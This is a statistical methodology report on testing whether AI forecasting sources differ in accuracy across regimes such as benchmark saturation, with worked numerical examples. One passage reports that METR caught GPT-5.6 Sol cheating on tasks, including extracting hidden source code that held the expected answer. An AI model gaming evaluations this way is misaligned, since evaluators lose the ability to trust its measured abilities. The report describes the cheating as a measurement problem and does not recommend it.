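Of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied, 29 had a saturation index of at least 0.7, their threshold for high saturation. Changing how the standard error depends on test size left only 18% to 23% of benchmarks in the same one of their five categories, which run from very low to very high, although the benchmarks' order changed little. The best score as a share of the attainable score is a simpler main measure, and the index can serve as a check.

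A benchmark score can depend on how the evaluator runs the test. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with neutral supporting software and 99.9% with specialized software. The benchmark is at its ceiling only with the specialized software, so the analyst has to choose one set-up in advance and use it throughout.

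### When the outcome is hard to measure

A saturated test also makes it harder to tell which forecast was right. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection of tasks from 170 to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But only five tasks take 16 hours or longer, according to the technology site The Decoder. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

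The estimates had become less certain even below that limit. In January, METR (2026) put the usual margin of error at a factor of about two in each direction and said it was growing as the tasks began to saturate. In March, METR (2026) found that other reasonable ways to fit the curve lowered estimates of recent models' time horizons at 50% success by up to 35% and raised those at 80% success by up to 100%.

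METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways and considers none of them robust. The last two columns of the table score two invented forecasts against each estimate.

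| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Loss, forecast of 12 hours | Loss, forecast of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 0.01 | 9.9 |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 6.6 | 0.2 |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Over 20 | Over 2 |

The 12-hour forecast wins easily under METR's standard rule and loses under the other two. The shortage of long tasks made the problem worse, because discarding the cheating attempts left no data on several of the most informative tasks.

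A score near the upper limit of what a test can measure can still show that some forecasts were worse than others. METR reported that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. This shows that a forecast of 4 hours was worse than one of 16, but it can't rank forecasts of 20 and 40 hours. The analyst should record such outcomes as lower bounds, because dropping them would remove questions mainly from the saturated regime, which is the one under study.

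Even with enough long tasks, equal steps on the time-horizon scale may not represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and count equally in a log-scale loss. They see no reason to assume that longer tasks will follow the pattern of the current ones.

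When models saturate a test, evaluators change it, which can interrupt the record. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks chosen for their relevance to AI research, including a contest in training a small language model and a set of conceptual arguments. When METR presented its new time-horizon tasks in November, Kinniment and colleagues described the abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

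### One series or many

Saturation has an advantage over compute growth because it differs between benchmarks on the same date. Compute growth for the whole field has a single value on any date, like the national interest rate in the housing study. In November 2026, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test of specialist work on which the best model scored only 12%, while many older benchmarks had little room left for higher scores.

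Suppose an analyst has forecasts from two sources for 20 benchmarks in each of four years, and compute growth slows in the last year. This gives 80 differences in loss between the sources, but only one slow year. Anything else unusual about that year, such as a new training method, could be mistaken for an effect of slower compute growth. If half the benchmarks were near their ceilings in every year, the analyst could instead compare the sources' relative accuracy on the two halves within each year. A year of fast progress would affect both halves, so it would be less likely to distort the comparison.

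The 80 differences would still not be independent, because the same few models set the records on most benchmarks. An apparent effect of saturation could also come from a benchmark's age or faulty questions, so the analyst should record both. In Akhtar and colleagues' sample, benchmarks with documented quality problems were more often saturated, but they were also older, averaging 51.5 months compared with 30.9 for the others.

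Saturation is also less relevant to the question most users of AI forecasts care about. A source that predicts the last few points of a benchmark well isn't necessarily good at dating AGI. Naam reports that from June to October, the length of tasks that AI completes with 80% success inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than METR's trend predicted. Compute growth bears more directly on long-range dates, but the data to test it don't exist yet.

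### Setting thresholds

The threshold that divides a condition into regimes should be based on the mechanism. In the logistic example, once the score is above about 84% of the ceiling, a forecast of no change is more accurate two periods ahead than a straight line. One period ahead, the straight line is still more accurate when the score starts at 90%, with an error of 3 points compared with 6 for no change. The right threshold therefore depends on the lead time and on how fast scores are rising.

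For questions a year or more ahead, an analyst might count a benchmark as near its ceiling once the best score reaches 80% of what is attainable. That figure is a judgement based on the example, not an estimate from AI forecasts, so the analyst should also report results for 70% and 90%. For compute, the analyst could classify growth as slow if the past year's rate was less than half the average of the previous five years. If compute had been growing fourfold a year, the cut-off would be twofold, because two years of twofold growth equal one year of fourfold growth.

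Before fixing a threshold, the analyst may count how many questions fall on each side, but shouldn't look at which source won them. Karthikeyan and colleagues used a regime's own weights only if it contained at least 13 distinct weeks of past data. An AI version of that rule should count separate dates or generations of models, since 20 benchmarks that the same new model beats on the same day are closer to one observation than to 20. (Estimating a threshold from the losses is also possible, but it needs more data and its own tests, which a later section covers.)

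Forecasts that were too high on SWE-bench Verified are part of the reason to consider saturation as a condition. The analyst therefore can't use those forecasts as evidence that saturation matters, and needs to test the idea on other benchmarks or later years.

### Keeping later information out

A condition can look more useful than it is if the analyst reconstructs it with data that nobody had when the forecast was made. The simplest cause is publication delay. Karthikeyan and colleagues shifted monthly US economic figures forward by 32 to 42 days to allow for this delay. The housing data also came out one to two weeks late. On held-out test data, allowing for a two-week delay raised the error of their combined four-week-ahead forecast from 1.2% to 2.3%.

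Delays in AI data can be much longer. Suppose a developer trains a model in March and releases it in September, and researchers publish an estimate of its training compute in December. A forecast dated 1 October can't use that estimate, even though the training happened six months earlier.

Revisions are harder to handle. Whitfill and colleagues built their series for OpenAI from tax filings and Epoch AI data. They converted spending into compute partly by guessing which chips the company had used, at what prices and how intensively. Later disclosures could change any of these guesses. Suppose an analyst sets the cut-off between slow and fast years at twofold growth in compute, and classes 2026 as slow because estimated growth is 1.8-fold. If new information then raises the estimate of compute at the end of that year by 30%, growth becomes 2.3-fold and 2026 becomes a fast year. A test run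 on the revised series would credit the analyst with a classification that wasn't available at the time.

Unreleased models cause a similar problem. Zvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had not accelerated, apart from one jump with Mythos. The acceleration became clear only when METR included Anthropic's internal models. An analyst who uses the pace of progress as a condition must therefore classify earlier dates by what was public at the time.

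An analyst who classifies forecasts by benchmark saturation is most likely to use later information by mistake when setting the benchmark's ceiling. If an audit in 2027 shows that a tenth of the benchmark's questions are faulty, the analyst can't use the lower ceiling to classify forecasts made in 2025. The analyst also can't use the highest score ever recorded as the ceiling for earlier dates, because that score may be the outcome the sources were trying to predict.

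Choices about method can also leak information from the test period. Karthikeyan and colleagues disclose that they first chose one smoothing setting using test-period data. They chose it again without those data, then fixed the whole system before opening a final set of results.

The best protection is to save a dated copy of each series at every forecast origin and use only that copy in later tests. For past dates with no saved copy, the analyst can assume a cautious publication delay, then repeat the classification with a longer one. If a forecast changes regime under the longer delay, the analyst should leave it out of the main comparison and separately report the results with it included.

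## Testing whether two sources' relative accuracy depends on a condition

After assigning each past forecast to a regime using only data available at its origin, the analyst tests whether the loss differences between two sources varied with the regime by more than would be expected by chance. The standard test, by Giacomini and White, builds on an older test of average accuracy. The AI examples below use invented numbers, except for one based on the XPT.

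### The test of equal average loss

The economists Diebold and Mariano published the older test in 1995. It divides the average loss difference over *n* questions by its standard error:

DM = (average ΔL) / √(*V*/*n*)

Here *V* is the variance of the loss differences, adjusted for any correlation between neighbouring ones. If two sources are equally accurate on average and *n* is large, DM roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so it falls outside ±1.96 only about 5% of the time. The calculation requires only forecasts and outcomes, so it works for a panel whose reasoning nobody can inspect.

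Two sources can be equally accurate on average but differ greatly within particular regimes, as the two invented sources in the first section did. Borup and Thyrsgaard (2017), in *Statistical tests for equal predictive ability across multiple forecasting methods*, found a real case among forecasts of the volatility of US shares from 2009 to 2013. Several methods had statistically indistinguishable average accuracy. Some of these outperformed simpler methods almost entirely because of their accuracy in market states that the paper labels "leverage" and "jump", while another did especially well in normal markets.

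### Making the test conditional

Giacomini and White's null hypothesis is that the expected loss difference is zero given everything known at the forecast origin, E[ΔL | *F*ₜ] = 0. If this is true, the loss difference multiplied by any quantity known at the origin also averages zero. An analyst can't check every such quantity, so they pick a few, called test variables, and check whether the loss difference multiplied by each one averages zero.

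With *q* test variables in a vector *h*, the calculation has four steps:

1. For each question, multiply the loss difference by every test variable to get a vector *Z* = *h*ΔL.
2. Average *Z* over the *n* questions to get *Z̄*.
3. Average the products *ZZ*′ to get a matrix Ω, which measures how variable the entries of *Z* are.
4. Compute *T* = *n Z̄*′ Ω⁻¹ *Z̄*.

*T* is a Wald statistic. It grows as the averages move away from zero relative to their noise. Under the null hypothesis and with many outcomes, *T* follows a chi-squared distribution with *q* degrees of freedom. The 5% cut-off is 3.84 for one test variable and 5.99 for two.

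These details come from the 2003 working paper. The 2006 journal version has the same limiting distribution, since both *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error* and Borup and Thyrsgaard restate its theorem with *q* degrees of freedom. The journal version's simulations are less reliable. According to *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability: Some Simulation Evidence* (McCracken 2019), the simulated data don't satisfy the hypotheses being tested, so they can't show how often the test rejects a true hypothesis. The working paper avoided this by setting each outcome to the midpoint of the two forecasts plus random noise, which makes the null hypothesis true. In its simulations, the test rejected slightly less often than it should.

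### A worked example

Suppose the loss differences between sources A and B average −0.3 in regime 1 and +0.3 in regime 2, with a standard deviation of 0.6 in each (using the number of questions as the divisor). Each regime has 12 questions, all independent. The overall average is zero, so the Diebold-Mariano (DM) statistic is also zero, and it would still be zero with a thousand questions per regime if these averages held.

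For the conditional test, let one test variable equal 1 in regime 1 and 0 otherwise, and let the other do the same for regime 2. (A constant and one regime indicator would give the same statistic.) No question belongs to both regimes, so *T* is the sum of one term per regime:

(questions in the regime) × (average ΔL)² / (average of ΔL²)

The average of ΔL² is the variance plus the squared mean, or 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45. Each regime therefore contributes 12 × 0.09 / 0.45 = 2.4 to *T*, so *T* is 4.8. With two degrees of freedom, the *p*-value (the chance of a statistic at least this large if the null hypothesis is true) is e^(−*T*/2), or about 0.09.

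| Questions per regime | DM | Contribution of each regime | *T* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 0.09 |
| 15 | 0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 0.02 |

The 12-question result depends on how variability is measured. Giacomini and White measure it around zero, the mean under the null hypothesis. Measuring it around each regime's own average would replace 0.45 with 0.36 and raise *T* to 6.0, just past the 5% cut-off. The two versions agree in large samples if the null hypothesis is true, but an analyst with a couple of dozen questions should choose one in advance.

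Giacomini and White also give a shortcut that works in any regression software. The analyst regresses ΔL on the test variables, without adding another constant, and multiplies *n* by the uncentred *R*², the share of the sum of squared loss differences that the regression explains. In the example, the regression predicts −0.3 and +0.3, so *R*² is 0.09/0.45 = 0.2, and *nR*² is 4.8 for 24 questions and 8.0 for 40.

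The shortcut assumes that loss differences have the same variance whatever the condition, which is doubtful for benchmark saturation because scores near a ceiling have little room to move. Suppose 12 questions near the ceiling have loss differences averaging −0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 12 others average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.6. The full calculation gives *T* = 6.0, but the shortcut gives 0.6 because noise in the second group hides the small but consistent difference in the first. A second version of the shortcut avoids this problem by regressing a column of ones on the products *h*ΔL, since *n* times the uncentred *R*² from that regression equals *T* exactly.

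### Choosing the test variables

The test can find only the patterns its variables describe. If A does better near benchmark ceilings and the analyst tests only for compute growth, the result may well be insignificant however much data there is. Giacomini and White call the free choice of variables a shortcoming but also an advantage, because it lets the analyst focus on the pattern that matters most.

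Adding more variables to be safe weakens the test if they are irrelevant. Each irrelevant variable raises *T* by about 1 on average but also raises the cut-off. In the example with 20 questions per regime, three irrelevant variables would typically raise *T* from 8 to about 11. The 5% cut-off for five variables is 11.07, so the *p*-value would rise from 0.02 to just over 0.05.

Using fewer variables can make the test more sensitive. In the example with 12 questions per regime, the analyst could use a single variable equal to −1 in regime 1 and +1 in regime 2. The statistic would still be 4.8, but with one degree of freedom the *p*-value would fall from 0.09 to 0.03. However, this version would miss a source that was better by the same amount in both regimes. An analyst who tried both versions and reported the smaller *p*-value would reject true null hypotheses more than 5% of the time.

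Giacomini and White suggest using past relative performance as a test variable, because a source that has been more accurate may remain so. This suits one-month-ahead economic forecasts better than AI forecasts. When a year-ahead forecast is made, the latest known loss difference comes from forecasts made at least a year earlier. The simple shortcut is also most misleading when past loss differences are the test variable. McCracken found that, with the previous loss difference as a test variable, the shortcut rejected a true null hypothesis 16% to 19% of the time, even with 1,000 forecasts. Allowing for changing variability brought the rate back to 5%.

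For two AI sources, a constant and an indicator for whether a benchmark is near its ceiling would be a reasonable pair of test variables. Any test variable must meet the previous section's requirements for a condition, including a mechanism and a threshold fixed in advance.

### What a rejection establishes

A test that uses a constant and a regime indicator can reject even when relative accuracy doesn't depend on the condition. Suppose the loss differences averaged −0.3 in both regimes. A would be better by the same margin in each, so a fixed weight would be appropriate. But squaring removes the sign, so each regime would contribute as much as before, and 20 questions per regime would again give *T* = 8.0. The analyst therefore has to test the difference between the regimes separately. If the regimes are the same size, this can be done with a single variable equal to −1 in one regime and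 +1 in the other. Its statistic in this example would be zero.

Even a clear difference between regimes doesn't show that the condition caused it. An apparent effect of benchmark saturation, for example, might really be an effect of the benchmarks' age. A past relationship also may not last. In Borup and Thyrsgaard's data, one standard method was consistently among the best in normal markets until the "flash crash" of May 2010, then dropped out of the best group completely. Nor does a rejection show that choosing or weighting sources by regime would improve the forecast, because that depends on how much error the rule for doing so adds.

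In a small sample, a failure to reject is weak evidence for the null hypothesis. If the true average loss differences were −0.3 in one regime and +0.3 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.6, the two-variable test with 12 questions per regime would reject only about half the time. In Giacomini and White's simulations, which had well over a hundred forecasts each, their test detected a correlation of 0.15 to 0.2 between successive loss differences a little more than half the time.

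According to *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, using an unbiased but noisy measurement of the outcome further reduces the test's power to detect real differences, but keeps its false positive rate at the stated level. Measurements of AI ability may be biased, particularly on saturated benchmarks, where METR's choice of how to treat cheating could reverse which forecast appears more accurate. If saturation biases the measurement, the test could find a difference that comes from the measurement rather than the forecasters.

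### Overlapping lead times

The calculation so far assumes that each forecast resolves before the source makes the next one. If a panel forecasts a year ahead every quarter, a surprise in one quarter affects four successive forecasts, so their errors are correlated. Clark and McCracken (2009), in *Nested Forecast Model Comparisons*, note that this correlation arises even when the forecasting model is correct, so better forecasters won't remove it.

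Giacomini and White correct for it by adding covariances to Ω. Let τ be the lead time measured in gaps between forecasts, which is four in this case. Forecasts τ or more gaps apart don't overlap, so the analyst needs only the covariances up to τ − 1:

Ω = Γ₀ + Σ *w*ⱼ(Γⱼ + Γⱼ′), for *j* = 1 to τ − 1

Γ₀ is the matrix used before, Γⱼ is the average product of each *Z* with the *Z* from *j* forecasts earlier, and the weights *w*ⱼ approach 1 as the number of forecasts grows.

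If overlap is the only source of correlation and the gap between the two sources' forecasts is constant, loss differences one, two and three quarters apart have correlations of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The variance then rises by a factor of 1 + 2(0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 4. If each regime also lasted one unbroken stretch, 40 quarterly forecasts would provide about as much information as ten independent ones. The earlier statistic of 8.0 would fall to 2.0, with a *p*-value of 0.37.

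In small samples the correction often falls short. The commonly used Newey–West weights would be 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 here. They multiply the variance by 2.75 instead of 4, which makes the statistic too large. Giving every covariance full weight can make the estimated variance negative. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) found that this happens frequently in Diebold–Mariano-type tests when the lead time is long and the sample is small.

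McCracken's simulations show that a conditional test can reject a true null hypothesis far too often at long lead times. He used a constant and an earlier loss difference as test variables, with forecasts 12 periods ahead. With 25 forecasts, a nominal 5% test rejected the true null 42% to 45% of the time. The rate fell to 12% to 14% with 175 forecasts and to 8% or 9% with 1,000. A monthly panel forecasting a year ahead would take about two years to produce 25 forecasts and more than 80 years to produce 1,000.

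### Zhu and Timmermann's objection

The null hypothesis itself is also open to attack. Under squared error, the loss difference between forecasts *f*₁ and *f*₂ of an outcome *y* factorizes:

(*y* − *f*₁)² − (*y* − *f*₂)² = (*f*₁ + *f*₂ − 2*y*)(*f*₁ − *f*₂)

Both forecasts are known when they are made, so only *y* is uncertain. If the forecasts differ, the expected loss difference is zero only when the expected outcome is (*f*₁ + *f*₂)/2. Giacomini and White had already proved this in 2003 and used it to build their simulations. Zhu and Timmermann argue that this result makes the null hypothesis untenable for the models economists usually compare.

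Economists often re-estimate a model on a rolling window, the most recent *m* observations. Each forecast then contains an estimation error that depends on which observations are in the window. For the midpoint condition to hold, the expected outcome would have to shift with those errors, which is implausible. The condition also fails whenever the expected outcome depends on anything older than the window, because neither forecast uses that information and so their midpoint doesn't either.

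McCracken constructed an exception. One forecast is always zero, the other is the average of, say, the last 25 values, and the next value is half that average plus noise. The midpoint condition then holds at every forecast origin, but only if the forecaster's window is also exactly 25 values. McCracken calls the null hypothesis "extremely narrow" and couldn't find an example that covered a wider set of regression models.

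If the null hypothesis is almost always false, rejecting it mainly shows that there were enough data. A false null also undermines the test as a comparison of average accuracy. The simplest version of the statistic ignores correlation between successive loss differences, which is justified only if the conditional null hypothesis is true. If it is false, loss differences can be correlated even for forecasts one period ahead, because rolling estimation uses overlapping data for neighbouring forecasts.

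Zhu and Timmermann simulated the consequences using an outcome that equals a constant plus noise. One forecast is the average of the last *m* outcomes, and the other is always zero. They chose the constant so that the squared bias of the zero forecast equals the extra variance from estimating the average, which makes the two forecasts equally accurate on average. A 5% test should therefore reject 5% of the time. The table gives the actual rejection rates over 10,000 simulated samples.

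| Noise | Window | Forecasts | Giacomini–White | Diebold–Mariano, Newey–West variance | Two-block *t*-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly skewed | 3 | 100 | 9% | 9% | 5% |
| Strongly skewed | 3 | 100 | 53% | 46% | 12% |
| Strongly skewed | 30 | 100 | 27% | 27% | 7% |
| Strongly skewed | 3 | 20,000 | 42% | 23% | 7% |

The 53% is among the worst results, and it occurs only when the window is tiny and the noise has rare, very large shocks. The simulations also test only for equal average loss, with a constant as the only test variable, so they don't measure how often a test with a regime indicator would wrongly find that accuracy depends on the regime.

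Economists and forecasters still use the test. For example, *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025) applies it as one of several checks on whether complex models forecast better than a simple regression.

### The block-based *t*-test

The last column of the table comes from a method that avoids estimating the correlations. The analyst divides the loss differences, in date order, into *K* blocks of equal length and averages each block. If the blocks are long enough, their averages are nearly independent, and an ordinary *t*-test on them is valid:

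*t* = (average of the block averages) / (their standard deviation / √*K*)

The statistic follows a *t*-distribution with *K* − 1 degrees of freedom. Correlation within a block makes the block averages more variable, so their standard deviation already reflects that correlation.

Suppose 40 loss differences fall into four blocks with averages of −0.5, −0.4, −0.1 and −0.2. Their mean is −0.3 and their standard deviation is 0.18, which gives a standard error of 0.091 and *t* = −0.3/0.091 = −3.3. With three degrees of freedom, *p* is just under 0.05. With two blocks, the averages would be −0.45 and −0.15, which give *t* = −2 and *p* = 0.30.

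Using fewer, longer blocks protects better against correlation but reduces the test's power. With two blocks, the test has one degree of freedom and a 5% cut-off of 12.7, so it rejects only when the two block averages are almost identical relative to their size. The analyst should fix *K* before computing any losses and make each block at least as long as the lead time.

Zhu and Timmermann propose the test for equal average loss. An analyst can adapt it to a condition by applying it to the products of the loss difference and a single test variable, or by comparing regimes within each block. Their proof assumes that the loss differences are stationary, meaning that their statistical behaviour stays the same over time. That is a strong assumption in a field where progress has sped up, but the test is still safer than one that also ignores correlation.

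### How far the objection reaches AI forecasts

The midpoint condition applies to people's forecasts as much as to a model's. If a panel forecasts a time horizon of 8 hours and a trend extrapolation forecasts 32, their expected squared errors on the log scale are equal only if the expected logarithm of the outcome equals the logarithm of 16 hours. The Brier score is also a squared error, so probability forecasts of 20% and 50% have equal expected scores only if the true probability is 35%. Under the logarithmic score, their expected scores are equal at about 34%.

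Two sources are very unlikely to tie exactly at every forecast origin, so the analyst should report the size of the difference in each regime. In the worked example with 12 questions per regime, a 95% interval for the average loss difference in regime 1 runs from about −0.7 to +0.1. That range, which includes a large advantage for A and a slight one for B, is more informative to a decision-maker than a *p*-value of 0.09.

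The argument about rolling windows is much weaker for judgmental forecasts. A panelist doesn't estimate a coefficient from the last *m* observations and may draw on decades of experience, so no fixed window rules out the midpoint condition. But people's outlooks persist, so a forecaster who expected slow progress in 2023 may still expect it in 2026, and would then underestimate several outcomes in a row. This persistence would make their loss differences correlated, and a test that ignored the correlation would still reject too often.

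Trend extrapolations are closer to the models Zhu and Timmermann had in mind. An analyst who refits the time-horizon trend every quarter to the latest two years of data is running a rolling regression, so their objection fully applies. Keeping a fixed starting date and adding new data doesn't solve the problem. In one of their examples with this kind of expanding window, a nominal 5% test of equal average loss rejected 25% of the time when the first forecast came after 5% of the data, and 16% of the time when it came after half.

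The test of equal average loss can fail when a model is fitted once and never updated, as a compute-based model published in 2020 might be. McCracken (2020), in *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability*, gives a counterexample to a theorem in the 2006 journal version of Giacomini and White's paper. In it, the test always rejects a true null hypothesis once there are enough forecasts. The error in the single estimate affects every later forecast, so averaging over more forecasts can't remove it. In McCracken's 2019 simulations of models fitted once to 25 observations, the false rejection rate rose from 15% with 25 forecasts to 70% with 1,000.

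This result is less of a problem for an analyst weighing published models. The null hypothesis concerns the method of fitting, averaged over all the estimates it might have produced, whereas the analyst has one model with one set of coefficients. If those coefficients make the model worse than its rival, a test that eventually shows this is right about the model, though not about the method.

The DM test can also fail when an analyst compares two of their own models and one contains the other, such as a trend with and without a term for compute growth. If the extra term is useless, the two models' errors become identical as the estimates improve, and the variance in the denominator of DM shrinks to zero along with the average. Clark and McCracken show that cut-offs from the normal distribution are then wrong, and use simulated samples to find the right ones. Comparisons between a panel and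 a trend don't have this problem.

### Questions that share a model release

The correction for overlapping lead times doesn't account for the dependence between questions whose answers are determined by the same new model. If that model is unexpectedly good, every source that expected slow progress does badly on all those questions.

The XPT shows how misleading it can be to treat related outcomes as independent. If the surge in language models behind all four of its outcomes counts as one event, there is only one observation, so a standard error can't be estimated. An ordinary *t*-test on the four differences in logarithmic loss between experts and superforecasters would ignore this and give *t* = −7.4 and a *p*-value of about 0.005, which would look like strong evidence that the experts were better.

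Most cases lie between complete dependence and none. If each release decides *k* questions, and the loss differences on any two of them have correlation *r*, the variance of the average loss difference is 1 + (*k* − 1)*r* times its value for independent questions. Suppose 40 questions come from eight releases, five from each, with a correlation of 0.5. The factor is 3, so the 40 questions give about as much information as 13 independent ones. If all the questions on a release fall in the same regime, as they would with compute growth, the statistic of 8.0 drops to about 2.7 and the *p*-value rises from 0.02 to 0.26.

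The dependence does less harm when each release decides questions in both regimes, as can happen with benchmark saturation. If a surprise shifts the loss differences in both regimes by the same amount, the shift cancels when the analyst subtracts one regime's average from the other's. In the table, each of six releases decides two questions near the ceiling and two that are not, and the regime averages are −0.3 and +0.3, as in the worked example.

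| Release | Average loss difference, near ceiling | Average loss difference, other benchmarks | Near ceiling minus other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.9 | +0.5 | −1.4 |
| 2 | 0.0 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | −0.5 | +0.4 | −0.9 |
| 4 | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| 5 | −0.4 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| 6 | −0.2 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Average | −0.3 | +0.3 | −0.6 |

The last column has a standard deviation of 0.59 and a standard error of 0.24, so *t* is −2.5 with five degrees of freedom and *p* is about 0.055. Treating the 24 questions as independent gave a *p* of 0.03 for the same difference between regimes. The grouped result is slightly weaker, but it doesn't assume that all 24 questions are independent.

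The analyst can group questions by the model whose score decided them. When several laboratories release models built with similar methods within a few weeks of each other, grouping by month or quarter is safer than grouping by release. A question that resolves without a new record belongs with the others that have the same deadline, because the lack of a strong release affected them all. Dropping such questions would exclude periods of slow progress.

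Even after grouping, forecasts in different groups may not be independent, because their periods can overlap. If a panel forecasts the December score in January, April and July, all three forecasts resolve on the same model and belong in the same group. But a year-ahead forecast made in July shares six months with one made in January, even though different models may decide them. Grouping by calendar year would account for most of this overlap, but five years of AI forecasts would then give only five observations, and compute growth might have changed regime only once in that time.

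## Testing with several sources, unknown thresholds and few outcomes

The tests in the previous section compare two sources across regimes fixed in advance. An AI analyst usually has more than two sources and may not know where the regimes begin and end. The number of pairwise tests grows quickly as sources are added. Five sources make ten pairs, so two regimes require 20 tests. If all five sources were equally accurate and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding at the 5% level would be 64%.

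### Eliminating sources within each regime

Bauer and Kazak (2025), in *Conditional Method Confidence Set*, replace the pairs with one procedure per regime. They adapt the model confidence set, which the economists Hansen, Lunde and Nason published in 2011 as a way to list the sources that the data can't distinguish from the best on average. The conditional version has four steps:

1. Sort past questions by the regime at the forecast origin, and treat each regime separately.
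2. For each source, subtract the average loss of all the sources still in the set from its own average loss, and divide by the standard error.
3. If the largest of these statistics exceeds a critical value, remove that source and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop. The remaining sources are the confidence set for that regime.

The analyst finds the critical value with a bootstrap. They first shift the losses so that every source has the same average in the regime, then draw blocks of neighbouring questions from it at random, with replacement. Repeating the draw many times shows how large the biggest statistic gets by chance, and the 95th percentile of these values is the critical value. Each draw keeps all the sources' losses on a question together, so the bootstrap accounts for errors the sources share. For AI forecasts, a sensible block would be all the questions decided by one model release.

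Suppose three sources have each answered 30 independent questions about benchmarks where scores are near the ceiling and 30 about other benchmarks. Suppose also that each source's losses have a standard deviation of 0.8 and are independent of the other sources' losses.

| Source | Average loss, near ceiling | Statistic | Average loss, other benchmarks | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | −2.0 | 1.30 | +0.4 |
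| B | 1.10 | −1.1 | 1.20 | −0.4 |
| C | 1.60 | +3.1 | 1.25 | 0.0 |

With three sources, the critical value is about 2.1, so the analyst drops C for benchmarks near the ceiling. Comparing A with B then gives a statistic of only 0.5, so the analyst keeps both. On the other benchmarks, all three sources stay. The analyst has learned that C is worse near the ceiling and that the data show no other differences.

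The pairwise Wald test from the previous section would also reject equal accuracy for A and C, with *T* = 6.6 against a cut-off of 5.99. But *T* adds the evidence from both regimes, so it doesn't show which regime led to the rejection. Giacomini and White's rule would then pick the source with the lower average loss in each regime. On the other benchmarks, it would pick C, whose average loss is lower by 0.05, a difference well within the noise.

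### How often the joint test misleads

Bauer and Kazak measured this problem in 10,000 simulated records, each with 500 losses split between two equally common regimes. Source 1 was better in regime 1, and a separate test of that regime would detect its advantage about 98% of the time. Source 2 was better in regime 2, and they varied the size of its advantage.

| Source 2's advantage in regime 2, as a share of source 1's in regime 1 | Separate test of regime 2 rejects | Joint Wald test rejects | Joint test rejects and the rule drops the better source in regime 2 |
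|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 95% | 40% |
| 25% | 17% | 96% | 15% |
| 50% | 51% | 98% | 2% |
| 100% | 98% | 100% | 0% |

When source 2's advantage was small, the large difference in regime 1 made the joint test reject, and the rule then chose between the sources in regime 2 almost at random. When the two sources were equally accurate in regime 2, the rule still dropped one of them in about 95% of the records.

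The joint test is more powerful than the separate tests when the differences are equally large in both regimes and point in opposite directions. In one such case it rejected 51% of the time, while the separate tests each rejected about 35% of the time. The joint test is less powerful when the difference is confined to a rare regime. When that regime covered a fifth of the record, the separate test detected the largest difference 85% of the time and the joint test detected it 74% of the time.

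In another simulation, ten sources were equally accurate on average but ranked in opposite orders in the two regimes. The ordinary model confidence set rarely removed any of them, while the conditional version removed more as the sample or the differences within each regime grew. The smallest of these samples had 150 losses, or about 75 per regime.

The procedure limits the chance of a false elimination to 5% in each regime, so with two independent regimes the chance of at least one can reach nearly 10%. It also assumes that the ranking within a regime doesn't reverse over time. That may be wrong for a regime such as "fast progress", as the swap in outlook between experts and superforecasters suggests.

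### Is one source at least as good everywhere?

Sometimes the analyst wants to know whether it is safe to use one source whatever the condition turns out to be. Li, Liao and Quaedvlieg (2020), in *Conditional Superior Predictive Ability*, provide a test for this. They call the source in question the benchmark (unrelated to an AI benchmark), and their null hypothesis is that no rival beats it at any value *x* of the condition:

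E[rival's loss − benchmark's loss | condition = *x*] ≥ 0, for every rival and every *x*

The test estimates each rival's expected loss minus the benchmark's as a smooth curve over the condition. It then places an upper confidence bound on the lowest point of all the curves. If that bound is below zero, the test rejects the hypothesis that no rival beats the benchmark under any condition, and the curves show where a rival does better. Because the lowest point could fall anywhere on the curves, the critical value comes from simulating how far they would stray by chance across the range of the condition. The simulation leaves out parts of the range where the rivals are clearly worse, since including them would needlessly weaken the test.

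Li and colleagues applied the test to six methods of forecasting the volatility of a US share index and 27 shares, with over 3,000 daily forecasts for each. The condition was the VIX, an index of expected market volatility. A method called HARQ had the lowest average loss, but when tested against all its rivals at once, it failed a test of average superiority for 2 of the 28 series and the conditional test for 8. The simplest method, which uses only the previous day's volatility, had more than twice HARQ's average loss. Yet it beat HARQ at some level of the VIX for 7 series, so an analyst who dropped it because of its average loss would have lost a useful source for extreme markets.

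Running the test once with each source as the benchmark gives a set of candidates for the source that is best everywhere. The set can be empty, because there may be no such source. In the first section's invented example, where A is more accurate in one regime and B in the other, the test would rule out both given enough data. Bauer and Kazak's procedure would instead keep each source in the regime where it is more accurate.

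The conditional confidence set therefore suits an analyst who will know the regime when making the forecast and can change sources accordingly. It requires separate regimes. Li and colleagues' uniform test suits an analyst who must choose one source before knowing the condition, as with a forecast for 2035 that depends on compute growth in the 2030s. It assumes that expected losses change smoothly with the condition, as they might with the rate of compute growth.

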